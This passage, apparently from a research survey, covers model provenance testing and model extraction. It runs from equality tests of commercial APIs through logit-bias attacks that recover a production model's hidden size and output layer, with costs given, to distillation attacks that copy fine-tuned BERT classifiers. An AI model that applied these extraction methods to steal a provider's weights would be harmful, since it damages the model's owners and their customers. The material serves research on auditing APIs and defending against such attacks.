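| Sampled tokens | One sampled next token after each of 3 million chosen openings | p = 0.00016 for OLMo-7B, an open model |
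| Phrase matching | 6.4 million tokens of text, with no queries | Median p = 0.002 for an unmodified Pythia model |
| Retraining | 640 tokens of text, with no queries | Median p = 0.0014 for OLMo 2 7B |

In the retraining version, the developer repeats the last part of A's training with the data in a new order and checks whether the suspect's text fits the original A better than it fits the retrained copies. The results for OLMo 2 varied widely between trials, and a quarter of the trials gave p-values above 0.06. In experiments with very small models, this version stopped working once the suspect's developer had fine-tuned on even 1% of the amount of data used in pre-training. This version therefore gives much weaker evidence against a fine-tuned service than the version that uses log-probabilities.

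That version failed mainly on small models. The three weakest results all came from 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also exposed a labelling error. A widely used Pythia model, supposedly trained on The Pile with duplicates removed, showed no trace of that dataset's training order but matched the full dataset's order with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

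The test needs no preparation, unlike a fingerprint that an owner trains into the model before release. Its main limitation is that it requires the order of the training data, and most companies keep their training data secret. A's developer could run the test, but the stranger could not unless the developer published the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest publishing the order of only part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check a claim.

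Price is a smaller obstacle. The researchers estimated that a test on a commercial API would cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. Their estimate assumes eight million short texts with seven next-token predictions each, or 56 million predictions. But if each prediction took a separate request, the API provider would probably notice.

### Which model is an API serving?

A customer who pays for a named model may want to know whether the API serves that exact model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this as a two-sample problem. They collect answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

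One test of whether an API's answers follow the same distribution as a trusted copy's compares pairs of answers to a prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 30% of positions on average, two from the API also match at 30%, and one from each match at 26%. The distance between the sources is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.08. To check whether chance could produce 0.08, the test draws pairs of samples from the trusted copy alone and calculates the distance for each pair. If fewer than 5% of these distances reach 0.08, the test classifies the API's distribution as different.

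In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected 77% of cases in which a provider had added a watermark or stored the weights at lower precision to save money. It nearly always detected a switch to a different model, except when both models came from the same family: it told Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B only 75% of the time. It also detected light fine-tuning on code more than half the time, even though the test prompts were Wikipedia passages.

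The last result shows why an equality test can't settle whether one model was derived from another. If the company fine-tuned A, its model should fail a test of equality with A but pass a test of derivation from A. A low p-value in the equality test is evidence that the models differ, while in the derivation test it is evidence that they are unusually similar.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each test cost less than a dollar. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, which could be lower precision, different sampling settings or another model. Some differences were large, though. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

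In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited a less regulated market of "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they send requests. They identified 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers. They then tested 24 endpoints from three of them with LLMmap, the eight-question tool for recognising known versions. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised.

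The researchers also measured the tools' error rates, using six endpoints of their own, three honest and three that served a substitute.

| | Honest endpoint wrongly flagged | Substitute missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

At a 3% false positive rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one failure on average, so false positives are unlikely to explain all eleven failures. But the trial covered only three advertised models, and the false positive rate may be higher for others.

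Evidence that an endpoint isn't serving the advertised model is also stronger than evidence of which model it serves instead. LLMmap matched two supposed GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But their answers were further from GLM-4-9B's signature than any official model's answers were from its own, so the true model may have been missing from the database. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a match as supporting an identification but not proving it. Even if an endpoint passes the test, the service can change models the next day.

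An auditor can also set an error rate by calibration. *IRIS*, a tool that *KBF* (2026) uses for comparison, scores genuine answers from the advertised model and marks the most unusual 5%. It then counts how many of the endpoint's answers are at least that unusual. Out of 100 independent answers, an honest endpoint should give about five. The tool rejects the endpoint if the count would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, which here means twelve or more. The calculation holds only if the genuine answers came from the same settings that the customer uses.

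### How well do the methods survive later changes?

A developer rarely gets to test an unmodified copy of its model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, therefore built LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 model instances based on seven public models. It covers 13 kinds of modification or deployment, including fine-tuning, lower-precision weights, merging, distillation, system prompts and retrieved documents. They tested eight methods of tracing a model's origin, four that need access to the suspect model's internals and four that use only its answers.

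The table gives the share of true derivatives each method found when its threshold allowed 1% of unrelated models to be flagged. The other columns give the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | What it examines | Found at 1% false positives | AUC, fine-tuned models | AUC, merged models |
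|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Weights | 99.2% | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| HuRef | Weights | 94.3% | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| REEF | Internal activations | 63.4% | 0.843 | 0.936 |
| Gradient | Responses to small internal changes | 37.4% | 0.731 | 0.818 |
| LLMmap | Answers | 39.2% | 0.535 | 0.579 |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers | 35.6% | 0.505 | 0.568 |
| SEF | Average meaning of answers | 28.2% | 0.542 | 0.578 |
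| TRAP | Answers to specially optimised prompts | 22.7% | 0.619 | 0.670 |

Methods that compare weights directly remained reliable under every change. The four methods that use only a model's answers missed most derivatives, and three of them scored close to chance after fine-tuning. System prompts affected them less. When Shao and colleagues gave the models role-playing instructions, the four methods scored about the same as on ordinary instruction-tuned models, with AUCs from 0.63 to 0.76. For someone testing the customer-service company's API, the company's fine-tuning is therefore a bigger obstacle than its hidden instructions.

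The result also depends on whether a suspect model is compared with a pre-trained or an instruction-tuned model. In tests for derivatives of Qwen2.5-14B, TRAP had an AUC of 0.504 with the pre-trained version and 0.889 with the instruction-tuned version. Shao and colleagues think instruction-tuned models give clearer signals because their answers are more consistent.

These results don't rule out a reliable test that uses only a model's answers. LLMmap is designed to tell closely related models apart, and Model Equality Testing is designed to detect any difference, so neither is well suited to finding fine-tuned descendants. The eight methods also did not include the comparison with controls, the training-order test, or any method based on signatures in the logits.

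### What else can look like descent

Shared training data can make independent models look related, as happened with the two Pythia models, and so can a shared teacher model. Suppose the customer-service company and a rival fine-tune different base models on answers from the same commercial chatbot. Their models may pick up the same phrases, refusals and mistakes, although neither derives from the other. A fair test would need control models that were also trained on that chatbot's answers.

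LeaFBench includes distilled models but doesn't resolve this problem. Both weight-based methods separated them perfectly from unrelated models, which makes sense only if the benchmark counts the model that supplied a student's starting weights as its ancestor. The answer-based methods had AUCs between 0.515 and 0.567 on the same models, perhaps because training on a teacher's text had obscured patterns in the base model's answers.

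System prompts cause a different error, because they make copies of one model answer differently. With 32 queries, the two-symbol method of *FLIPS* (2026) told apart 237 instances of only 25 models with 77% accuracy. A customer who runs an equality test against a copy without a system prompt might therefore conclude that the model was substituted when it had only been given a harmless instruction.

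A merged model has more than one ancestor because it combines the weights of several models, sometimes in very unequal shares. One model in LeaFBench, dot-v2.7, contains so little of TinyLlama that all the weight-based methods compared in *SELF* (2025) failed to connect the two. Whether such a model is "derived from" TinyLlama depends partly on how the term is defined. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) allows for multiple ancestors by returning a set of models instead of a single name. It removes the candidate that is significantly more similar than the rest, retests the others, and repeats this until none stands out. The procedure aims to include every true relative with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

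A service may also pass requests to a model that it doesn't own, as some have reportedly done with Anthropic's Claude. A test would then correctly identify the model that answered, but not the origin of the service's own model. If the service passes on only some requests, the signal weakens. Suppose it sends a quarter of its prompts to a model derived from A, which agrees with A 72% of the time, and the rest to an unrelated model, which agrees with A 60% of the time. Overall agreement is 63%. Against a control at 60%, 1,000 prompts give a z of only 1.4, too low to report. With 10,000 prompts, z would be 4.4, but a test that sensitive also detects more of the small similarities that are unrelated to descent.

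### One derivative among 200 suspects

Even a test with a known error rate can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose A's developer screens 200 services, of which only one uses a model derived from A. The test detects 90% of true derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 true derivative | 0.90 | 0.10 |
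| 199 unrelated models | 1.99 | 197.01 |

On average, 0.90 of the 2.89 flagged models are true derivatives, so about 31% of flags are correct. A test that never missed a derivative would raise this to 33%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 98%. With LLMmap's 39% detection rate on LeaFBench and a 1% false positive rate, only 16% of flags would be correct.

For the same reason, the precision that Nikolić and colleagues measured doesn't carry over to such a search. Most of the models in their collections were derived from another model, so there were few chances to wrongly identify an unrelated model as a derivative.

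A flag is more likely to be correct if the developer already has other reasons to suspect the model. When users found references to Kimi in Cursor's model, they had a reason to test that model against Kimi in particular. If such evidence already made it 50% likely that one model was derived from the other, a flag from the same test would be correct 99% of the time.

Repeating the test on new prompts would help only with false positives caused by an unlucky sample of prompts, not with pairs like the two Pythia models.

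## When do queries recover a model's actual parameters?

Recovering parameters by treating a model's answers as equations works best when the model is simple. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this with logistic regression, which has one weight for each input and one bias. It returns the probability that an input x belongs to a class:

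p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Taking the logarithm of the odds removes the exponential:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough, as long as no equation follows from the others.

Suppose the customer-service company uses such a model to decide whether a message needs a human agent. The model has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5. An attacker who knows none of these numbers sends three queries.

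| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

If the API rounded its probabilities to two decimals, the attacker would get weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49, which are still close to the true values. If it returned only "yes" or "no", infinitely many models would fit the three answers, and the attacker would have to search for the inputs at which the answer changes.

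Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions trained on several public datasets with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. The researchers also extracted models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services. An Amazon model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The number of queries depends on the number of parameters, not on the amount of training data. Attacks that used only labels, without probabilities, needed up to 100 times as many queries but still produced copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

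The method is less exact for neural networks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one with 2,225 parameters. Its equations have no direct solution, so they searched for parameters that fitted the network's answers. The copy agreed with the original on 94.3% of random inputs after 1,112 queries, and on 99.99% after 11,125. Even with agreement this high, the copy's parameters can differ from the original's.

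### Exact recovery of small networks

Cryptographers recover a network's weights by exploiting a common type of neuron, the ReLU, which passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero. A network of ReLUs is linear within each small region of inputs, and its slope changes wherever a neuron switches on or off. An attacker who finds enough of these bends can calculate that neuron's weights, up to a scaling factor, and move on to the next layer. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, did this with image classifiers that return only a label and have four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. It assumes that the attacker knows the architecture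 and can send any numbers as input, and that the network calculates with high precision. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need to know the architecture by recovering it too, while *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) treats limited numerical precision as still an obstacle.

Matching predictions don't prove that an attack recovered the right weights. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) first used the original model's weights to determine each neuron's sign. Without access to those weights, the attack got more signs wrong, but the copy's predictions still agreed closely with the original's.

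None of these methods works on a whole language model, for reasons listed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). Users can send only tokens, so they can't change an input slightly to look for a bend. Language models generally use other kinds of neuron and contain components the attacks can't handle, such as attention. APIs also return numbers of limited precision. Size would be a problem even without these obstacles. Copying the 2,225-parameter network almost perfectly took five queries per parameter, and at that rate a model with 7 billion parameters would take 35 billion queries.

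### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues, who included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, instead attacked only the last layer. Just before a language model calculates its logits, it has turned the text into a hidden vector g of h numbers. The output layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W g

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden vector. The original LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes from 4,096 to 8,192. Each model calculates all 32,000 logits from the few thousand numbers in its hidden vector, so the logits can't vary independently.

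A model with five tokens and a hidden size of two shows the consequence. The columns on the right are the logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, g = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, g = (2, 1) | Prompt 3, g = (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approved | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| pending | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| denied | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| delayed | (2, −1) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| sent | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

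An attacker who sees only the logits can work out that the third column is the sum of the first two. Any further prompt would also give some multiple of the first column plus some multiple of the second. Only two columns are therefore independent, so their rank is two, which equals the hidden size, h. With a real model, the attacker keeps sending prompts until new ones stop raising the rank, which takes slightly more than h prompts.

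Because of rounding, real logit vectors are never exact combinations of each other. The attacker therefore uses a singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes to the data, and looks for where the contributions suddenly become tiny. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, Carlini and colleagues found this drop at 2,047, one short of the true hidden size of 2,048. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model's hidden vectors occupy only 757 dimensions. The rank therefore gives only a minimum for the hidden size.

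The same logits also reveal the matrix W, but only up to an unknown linear transformation. For any invertible h × h matrix G,

(W G)(G⁻¹ g) = W g

In the small example, doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden vector would leave all fifteen logits unchanged, so an attacker who sees only logits can't tell which version the model uses. Carlini and colleagues show that the attacker could in principle narrow G down to something like a rotation, but they have no efficient way to do it. Even then, the attacker couldn't narrow G down any further, because a transformer's earlier layers can absorb a rotation without changing any output. With a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, W contains about 410 million numbers, and the attack leaves the roughly 17 million numbers in G unknown.

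### Getting the logits out of an API

Commercial APIs don't return complete logits, so Carlini and colleagues reconstructed them from the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. They used logit bias, a number that many APIs at the time let customers add to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. Developers use it to block unwanted words or to keep a model to a fixed set of answers, but an attacker can use it to push any token into the list of most likely ones.

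In the refund example, "approved" had a logit of 2 and "denied" a logit of 0. If the attacker adds 10 to the logit of "denied", its log-probability is 8 higher than that of "approved". He subtracts the 10 and gets −2, the true difference between the two logits. An API that returns five log-probabilities lets him compare four tokens with "approved" in each query, so he needs 25,000 queries to read a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens for one prompt. If he wants only the hidden size, h, he can save money by reading slightly more than h tokens for each prompt.

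With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models in early 2024.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of extracting W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

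OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models. The researchers extracted W only for ada and babbage, checked it against the real weights, and then deleted the data. After allowing for G, the typical error was less than 0.0007. In the researchers' tests on open models, random weights gave an error of about 0.02.

A second team tried to find the undisclosed embedding size of gpt-3.5-turbo. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 logit vectors from a version of the model in February 2024 and found a drop in their singular values between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, since designers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs would have raised the count. From this they inferred about 7 billion active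 parameters, as in most known models of that width. The measurement itself gives only an upper limit of about 4,650, and the parameter count also depends on two assumptions about how OpenAI designs its models.

These attacks recover a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for that part and no obvious way to reach the layer before it. However, a competitor can use the hidden size to estimate how large the model is, which companies often keep secret.

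OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers told them about the attack. Removing log-probabilities alone doesn't stop it, because an attacker with access to logit bias can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token. The bias required is the gap between that token's logit and the top one. Carlini and colleagues' best version took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the API returned five log-probabilities. They suggested removing logit bias, or refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. According to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI initially seemed to rely on the added expense.

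### The same logits as a signature

In the five-token example, every column of logits satisfies three equations:

- denied = approved + pending
- delayed = 2 × approved − pending
- sent = approved − pending

Another model with five tokens and a hidden size of two would satisfy different equations. Someone who receives the logits (3, 3, 5, 3, 0) can tell that the first model didn't produce them, because 5 is not 3 + 3. A real model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096 satisfies 95,904 independent equations, and two separately trained models would almost never share them all. Someone who has log-probabilities instead of logits can subtract the average from each vector and apply the same test to the result.

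Finlayson and colleagues identify a model by its image, the set of logit vectors it can produce. They took an output from one checkpoint of Pythia-70M (a copy saved partway through training) and compared it with the images of other checkpoints and similar models. The output matched only the image of the checkpoint that produced it, and not even those of the checkpoints saved just before and after.

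A change in the image also gives a customer some idea of what the provider has changed.

| Logits for the same prompt | Image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No change |
| Different | Same | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left W alone |
| Different | Changed by a low-rank matrix | A LoRA adapter on W |
| Different | Changed completely | Full fine-tuning |

A hidden prompt changes g but not W, so the three equations still hold. If fine-tuning changed the row for "denied" from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1), the first equation would fail. An investigator with logits from before and after an update might be able to isolate a LoRA adapter's change to W. Finlayson and colleagues proposed this but didn't test it, and left finding an efficient algorithm to others.

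LoRA adapters often change only a model's inner layers. If the customer-service company used one like that, its model would have exactly the same image as the public base model, however much its answers about refunds had changed. Identifying the model from its text would be harder, because fine-tuning and system prompts both change its wording. If the company had instead fine-tuned every weight, even slightly, the images would differ. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a mismatch therefore doesn't rule out descent from the base model, though a match is strong evidence that the service uses the base model's output layer.

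Checking a known candidate also takes far fewer queries than measuring an unknown model. The investigator downloads the candidate's W, asks the service for slightly more than h logits from one prompt, uses h of them to solve for g, and checks whether the rest fit. With a hidden size of 4,096, getting 4,200 logits at four per query would take 1,050 queries. Finding the hidden size of an unknown model would take 4,200 logits from each of about 4,200 prompts, or roughly 4.4 million queries at the same rate.

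Stealing the output layer and identifying the model require the same data. The number of independent directions in the logits gives the hidden size, and the directions give both the output layer, up to G, and the signature. A provider that hides the logits to protect its output layer therefore also prevents customers from checking which model they are paying for. Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a vulnerability and proposed fixes. Finlayson and colleagues, who found it independently, thought providers should consider leaving it open because it lets customers audit a service and gives competitors little. The evidence so far supports their view that competitors gain little, since neither team showed that knowing the output layer improves a copy. Finlayson and colleagues do describe one indirect benefit to a copier. Once somebody has measured a model's image, anyone can reconstruct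 all the logits for a new prompt from just h of them, so collecting complete probabilities as training data takes fewer queries.

### A signature that is harder to forge

Anyone who has measured a model's image can also forge outputs that lie in it. In the five-token example, adding two genuine columns gives a new column that satisfies all three equations, even if the model never produced it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a second constraint that is much harder for a forger to satisfy.

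Nearly all current language models normalise the hidden vector before the output layer, which in the simplest case means scaling it to a fixed length. All vectors of one length lie on a sphere, and multiplying a sphere by W stretches and rotates it into an ellipse, or its equivalent in many dimensions. The five-token model had no such step. If it scaled every hidden vector to the length of the first two, √5, then its logits would also satisfy

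approved² + pending² = 5

The first two columns pass, since 1 + 4 and 4 + 1 both equal 5. The third satisfies the three linear equations but gives 9 + 9 = 18, so this model could not have produced it.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the method on outputs from four open models, Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. They first adjusted each output to fit the other models' linear equations, as a forger would. Each output was still several orders of magnitude closer to its true source's ellipse than to any other model's. The method also distinguished the final Olmo 2 from the checkpoint before it. It is therefore a good way to test whether a service runs one exact version of a model, but it works poorly for finding descendants whose output layer has changed.

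To forge this signature, an attacker would first have to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. An ellipse in h dimensions, where h is the model's hidden size, has h(h + 3)/2 unknown coefficients. That is 5 for a hidden size of 2 and about 8.4 million for 4,096. The attacker needs at least that many outputs, and each takes many queries, so the total cost of the queries grows slightly faster than the cube of the hidden size.

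| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The calculation is a bigger obstacle than the price. Fitting the ellipse takes time proportional to the sixth power of the hidden size, so doubling the size multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a model with a million parameters and a hidden size of 64. They timed the calculation at hidden sizes up to 256 and extrapolated that it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model. They warn that this figure is only a rough guide, and they couldn't rule out a faster method.

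They suggest that a provider could give its ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the log-probabilities against the ellipse without seeing the rest of the model. Someone could still splice genuine outputs into a conversation that never happened, so the third party would need a further check, such as a record of everything the model had produced. The scheme also doesn't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone can calculate its ellipse directly. If the customer-service company had left a public base model's last layers unchanged, a forger could produce log-probabilities that appeared to come from the company.

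### What APIs still expose

Published accounts disagree about how much current APIs reveal. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) said that OpenAI's API offered logit bias and the log-probability of the top token, which together are enough to recover every logit. A few months later, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) lists the top 20 probabilities for GPT-4 and Gemini and the top five for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, report that most commercial providers now show only the log-probability of the token the model picked and no longer allow logit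 bias.

Some of the disagreement is probably because providers set different limits for different models, and older models may keep options that newer ones have lost. For recovering parameters, the number of log-probabilities matters less than whether the customer can choose the tokens. A list of the 20 most likely tokens covers most of the probability but very little of a 100,000-token vocabulary. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) calculates how much two distributions can differ if both fit such a list. If the listed tokens have a combined probability of 97%, the difference is at most 3% in total. That gap is small for someone training a copy, but the attack on the output layer needs thousands of the logits that the list leaves out.

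Ellis and colleagues showed that an attacker can still estimate a model's hidden size when the API returns only one log-probability and no longer accepts logit bias. Their method, NightVision, sends prompts that mix scripts, emoji and symbols, which spread the model's probability across many possible next tokens. It samples each prompt many times at a temperature of 2, collecting thousands of different tokens and their log-probabilities. It keeps the tokens that appeared for every prompt it retains, arranges their log-probabilities in a table, and estimates the hidden size from the table's rank.

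NightVision doesn't recover any weights, and its estimates of hidden size were off by 23% on average across 32 open models. The estimate was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. For a true size of 4,096, a 23% error would give about 3,150 or 5,040, so the method can distinguish a small model from a large one but often not two neighbouring sizes. It needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, which would cost over $200,000 at $1 per million tokens. NightVision also measures how long the model takes to produce its first token. It used this time and an accurate hidden size to estimate the number of layers and parameters, with an average error of about 53% for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

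| What the API offers | What an outsider can recover with known methods |
|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities and logit bias | Hidden size, output layer up to G, and both signatures, at four logits per query |
| One log-probability and logit bias | Hidden size, output layer up to G, and both signatures, at about one logit per query and with less precision |
| Text and logit bias | Hidden size and output layer up to G, at about 3.7 queries per logit |
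| One log-probability, no logit bias | A rough hidden size, at very high cost |
| Text only | A rough parameter count, from how many obscure facts the model knows |

Only someone who already knows the ellipse in the first two rows, such as the model's owner, can use it as a signature. The method in the last row, from Li (2026) as described by Ellis and colleagues, compares a model's score on obscure factual questions with the scores of open models of known size.

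The customer-service company's API probably belongs in the last row, since a support product has little reason to offer log-probabilities or logit bias. An attacker there can't use these methods to recover any of the model's weights, but can still collect the model's replies and train a copy on them.

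## How is a fine-tuned model copied, and does knowing its base model help?

A thief can copy the customer-service company's message sorter by distillation, without seeing its weights. He sends messages to the API and fine-tunes a public base model on the answers. If the API returns a probability p_k for each class k, he adjusts the copy's probabilities q_k to minimise

−Σ_x Σ_k p_k(x) log q_k(x)

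over all his messages x. If the API returns only a label, p_k is 1 for that label and 0 for the others. He keeps some messages out of the training and compares the copy's answers to them with the API's, which gives him the copy's fidelity. To measure its accuracy, he needs messages whose correct answers he already knows.

The thief must also choose which base model to start from. Jagielski and colleagues list the original's base model as something an attacker may know in advance, since many companies build on public models. If starting from the same base gives a better copy, or an equally good one with fewer queries, tracing a model's origin is a useful first step towards stealing it.

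### Copying BERT with nonsense

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) began the research on stealing fine-tuned language models with *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*. BERT is a public Google model that turns text into vectors. Developers adapt it to a task by adding a small output layer and fine-tuning the whole network. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-large, the 24-layer version, for four tasks and then attacked their own models, starting each copy from the same public BERT-large.

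The attacker had none of the original training data and queried the model with either strings of words drawn at random from Wikipedia's vocabulary or real text from Wikipedia. For tasks that needed a question about a passage, the researchers picked words from the passage at random, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. For tasks that needed two related sentences, they copied one sentence and replaced three of its words.

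In the table, the question-answering scores are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The last column compares the Wikipedia copy with the original.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? (SST2) | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
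| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? (MNLI) | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Find the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage (BoolQ) | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | Not reported | 72.7% | 84.7% |

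The yes-or-no copy is worse than it looks because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. The cheaper copy gained about a third of the original's advantage over that rule, and the $516 copy gained about three quarters.

Fewer queries were often enough. With a tenth as many queries, the sentiment copy still reached 89.6%, though the question-answering copy fell to 72.4. With ten times as many, the question-answering copy rose to 89.4, close to the original's 90.6. Hiding the probabilities gave the victim little protection, since the three classifiers' copies lost less than one percentage point each when the API returned only labels.

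The Wikipedia copies scored higher for agreement with their originals than for accuracy, but they were far from functionally equivalent to them. On ordinary test questions, five question-answering models trained on the real data, differing only in their random choices, agreed with one another at 90.4 F1, while the copy agreed with its original at only 86.6. On new nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages, the copy and its original agreed at 59.2, although the copy had trained on questions of exactly that kind. The five independent models agreed at 53.0 on these questions, so the copy had learned only a little of its original's particular behaviour there.

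### Why nonsense can work

Part of the explanation is that some nonsense questions have a fairly definite answer for a model trained on the task. Krishna and colleagues sorted the questions by how well the five independent models agreed on them. Copies trained on the high-agreement questions beat copies trained on the same number of random ones. People mostly couldn't see the answers the models agreed on. On questions where all five models agreed, three annotators chose the models' answer less than a quarter of the time, compared with 77% for the correct answers to real questions.

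The copy's own pre-training matters more. The researchers repeated the attack with QANet, a small question-answering network whose weights start out random except for pre-trained word vectors. It scored 79.5 when trained on real questions with the victim's answers, but 58.9, more than 20 points lower, when trained on Wikipedia passages with nonsense questions. The same change lowered the BERT copy's score by only 4.5 points. BERT already had a good representation of English, so the copy had to learn only the task from the victim's answers.

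Real text of the right kind works better still. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes copying four BERT classifiers by sending them product reviews or news articles. The classifier of blog topics scored 97.1%. Its copy scored 88.2% when trained on its answers to reviews and 83.1% when trained on its answers to news. At Google's prices, a set of queries as large as the training data cost $7 to $520. If the thief can get another firm's support messages, they would therefore work better than Wikipedia.

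### When the copy starts from a different base

BERT also comes in a 12-layer version. Krishna and colleagues tried every pairing of the two sizes, and He and colleagues did the same for a news-topic classifier. The last column shows how often misspelled texts designed to fool the copy also fooled the original.

| Original | Copy | MNLI | SQuAD | News topics | Fooled the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
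| 24 layers | 24 layers | 77.8% | 86.1 | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| 12 layers | 24 layers | 76.3% | 84.2 | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| 12 layers | 12 layers | 75.7% | 83.0 | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| 24 layers | 12 layers | 72.5% | 81.2 | 89.9% | 42.7% |

A larger base makes a better copy regardless of the original, which can hide the effect of matching. Comparing the average score of the two matched pairs with that of the two mismatched pairs removes this problem, because each average includes each size once as the original and once as the copy. By this comparison, matching adds about 2.4 points on MNLI, 1.9 on SQuAD and 0.5 on news topics. These differences are small and come from single scores without margins of error. They may also understate the effect of using an unrelated base, since the two BERT models are very similar.

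The gain was larger for reconnaissance, in which an attacker studies the copy to find inputs that fool the original. Matching the base model raised the share of misspelled texts that fooled the original by about 13 percentage points on average. When the original had 12 layers, the copy with the same base revealed more of its weaknesses than the more accurate 24-layer copy did.

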